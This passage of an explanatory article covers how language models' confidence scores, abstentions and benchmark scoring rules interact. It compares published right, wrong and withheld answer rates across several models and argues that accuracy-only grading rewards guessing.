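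The filter is in production, but these figures come from answers that experts graded offline. The sample was selected partly by user feedback, so its 10% error rate may differ from that of everyday traffic. Huang and colleagues do not report whether agents made fewer mistakes or resolved more cases with the filter. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the data are confidential.

They also give no results from before and after fine-tuning the answering model, though they warn that switching to another language model may require retraining the filter.

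### When people see the confidence score

A system can also show every answer with its confidence and let the reader decide what to trust. Calibration matters more here, because readers are likely to take the number at face value. Someone who checks every answer with a confidence below 55% would check four of the ten example answers, three of which are wrong. After retraining replaces each confidence c with 0.5 + c/2, the same person would check none. An operator can correct a threshold built into the system, but cannot change the cutoff each reader uses.

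Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many studies of trained confidence scores cited collaboration with people as a motive, but that none had tested the scores on users. In their own user study, the scores influenced how people used a language model's answers. This influence is useful only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, users may reject right answers or accept wrong ones with more conviction.

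### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Many question-answering products have no separate filter for low-confidence answers and rely on the model to answer "I don't know" when appropriate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary benchmarks discourage this, because right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. With 1 point per correct answer and no penalty for mistakes, the guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining model 60. Subtracting 1 point per mistake lowers the guessing model's score to 28 and leaves the abstaining model, which made no mistakes, at 60.

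*Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that adding specialised tests for false statements will not be enough as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten benchmarks it surveys, only WildBench, which rates responses on a scale of 1 to 10, may give partial credit for "I don't know". However, WildBench's rating guide suggests that this answer could score lower than a fair response that contains false statements.

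The remedy it proposes, stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may rank above a less cautious one under one scoring rule and below it under another, and its developer cannot know which rule to prepare for. Stating the confidence threshold makes one policy best whatever the penalty. Models would still have to learn to follow such instructions, since GPT-4o and the Qwen3-14B models trained to abstain followed them only weakly.

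*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a peer-reviewed version of the argument that scoring models on accuracy encourages them to hallucinate. The argument does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers' efforts to do well on accuracy benchmarks.

### Published rates of right, wrong and withheld answers

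Some tests count abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions and a ChatGPT-based grader that marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's web article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the rate of each outcome for two OpenAI models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, gives Claude Mythos Preview's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions.

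AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, calculates an index by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Abstentions count as zero, so subtracting the index from the accuracy gives roughly the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 for GPT-5.5, which implies that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. A version from autumn 2026 lists an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The table also gives each model's selective risk.

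| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | about 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 24% |

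On SimpleQA, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each mistake is penalized by more than 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a system that never answered would score higher than either. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty. These faults hardly matter at the two models' error rates, but they would account for more than half of a 5% risk target.

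The penalty for wrong answers in AA-Omniscience also changes how the models rank. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). Given its index score of 33 and an accuracy no higher than 56%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered at most about 23% of the questions wrongly. In the autumn list, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54.

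Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to confuse with selective risk. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained on. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, 5 wrong and abstains on 5, its hallucination rate is 50%, but only 5% of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 10 right, 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has the same hallucination rate, but 82% of its answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5 rose to 50% because the model answers more often when it is unsure.

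Each of these results gives a model's error rate at only one level of coverage, the one that resulted from its training. Two models with different abstention rates may be equally good at ranking their answers by confidence but use different thresholds for answering. Researchers also chose the test questions, and at least the AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard figures come from models without web search. The results therefore cannot be used to predict the error rate in a product that searches for documents or receives easier questions.

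A new release can change when a model abstains. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card, a public report on tests of a new model, that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, is slightly lower. If that small difference is not due to chance, fewer than half of the additional answers were right. An operator who relies on the model's own abstention would get this change with the update and have no threshold to adjust to undo it.

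This comparison of two releases comes closest to a before-and-after measurement of a model in use, but it doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of other changes to the model. Neither Anthropic's card nor the Capital One study reports coverage and selective risk for one deployed system before and after fine-tuning. To show whether the old threshold no longer fits or the confidence scores have become worse at ranking answers, an operator would have to publish both figures on the same questions, once with the old threshold and once with a newly chosen one.
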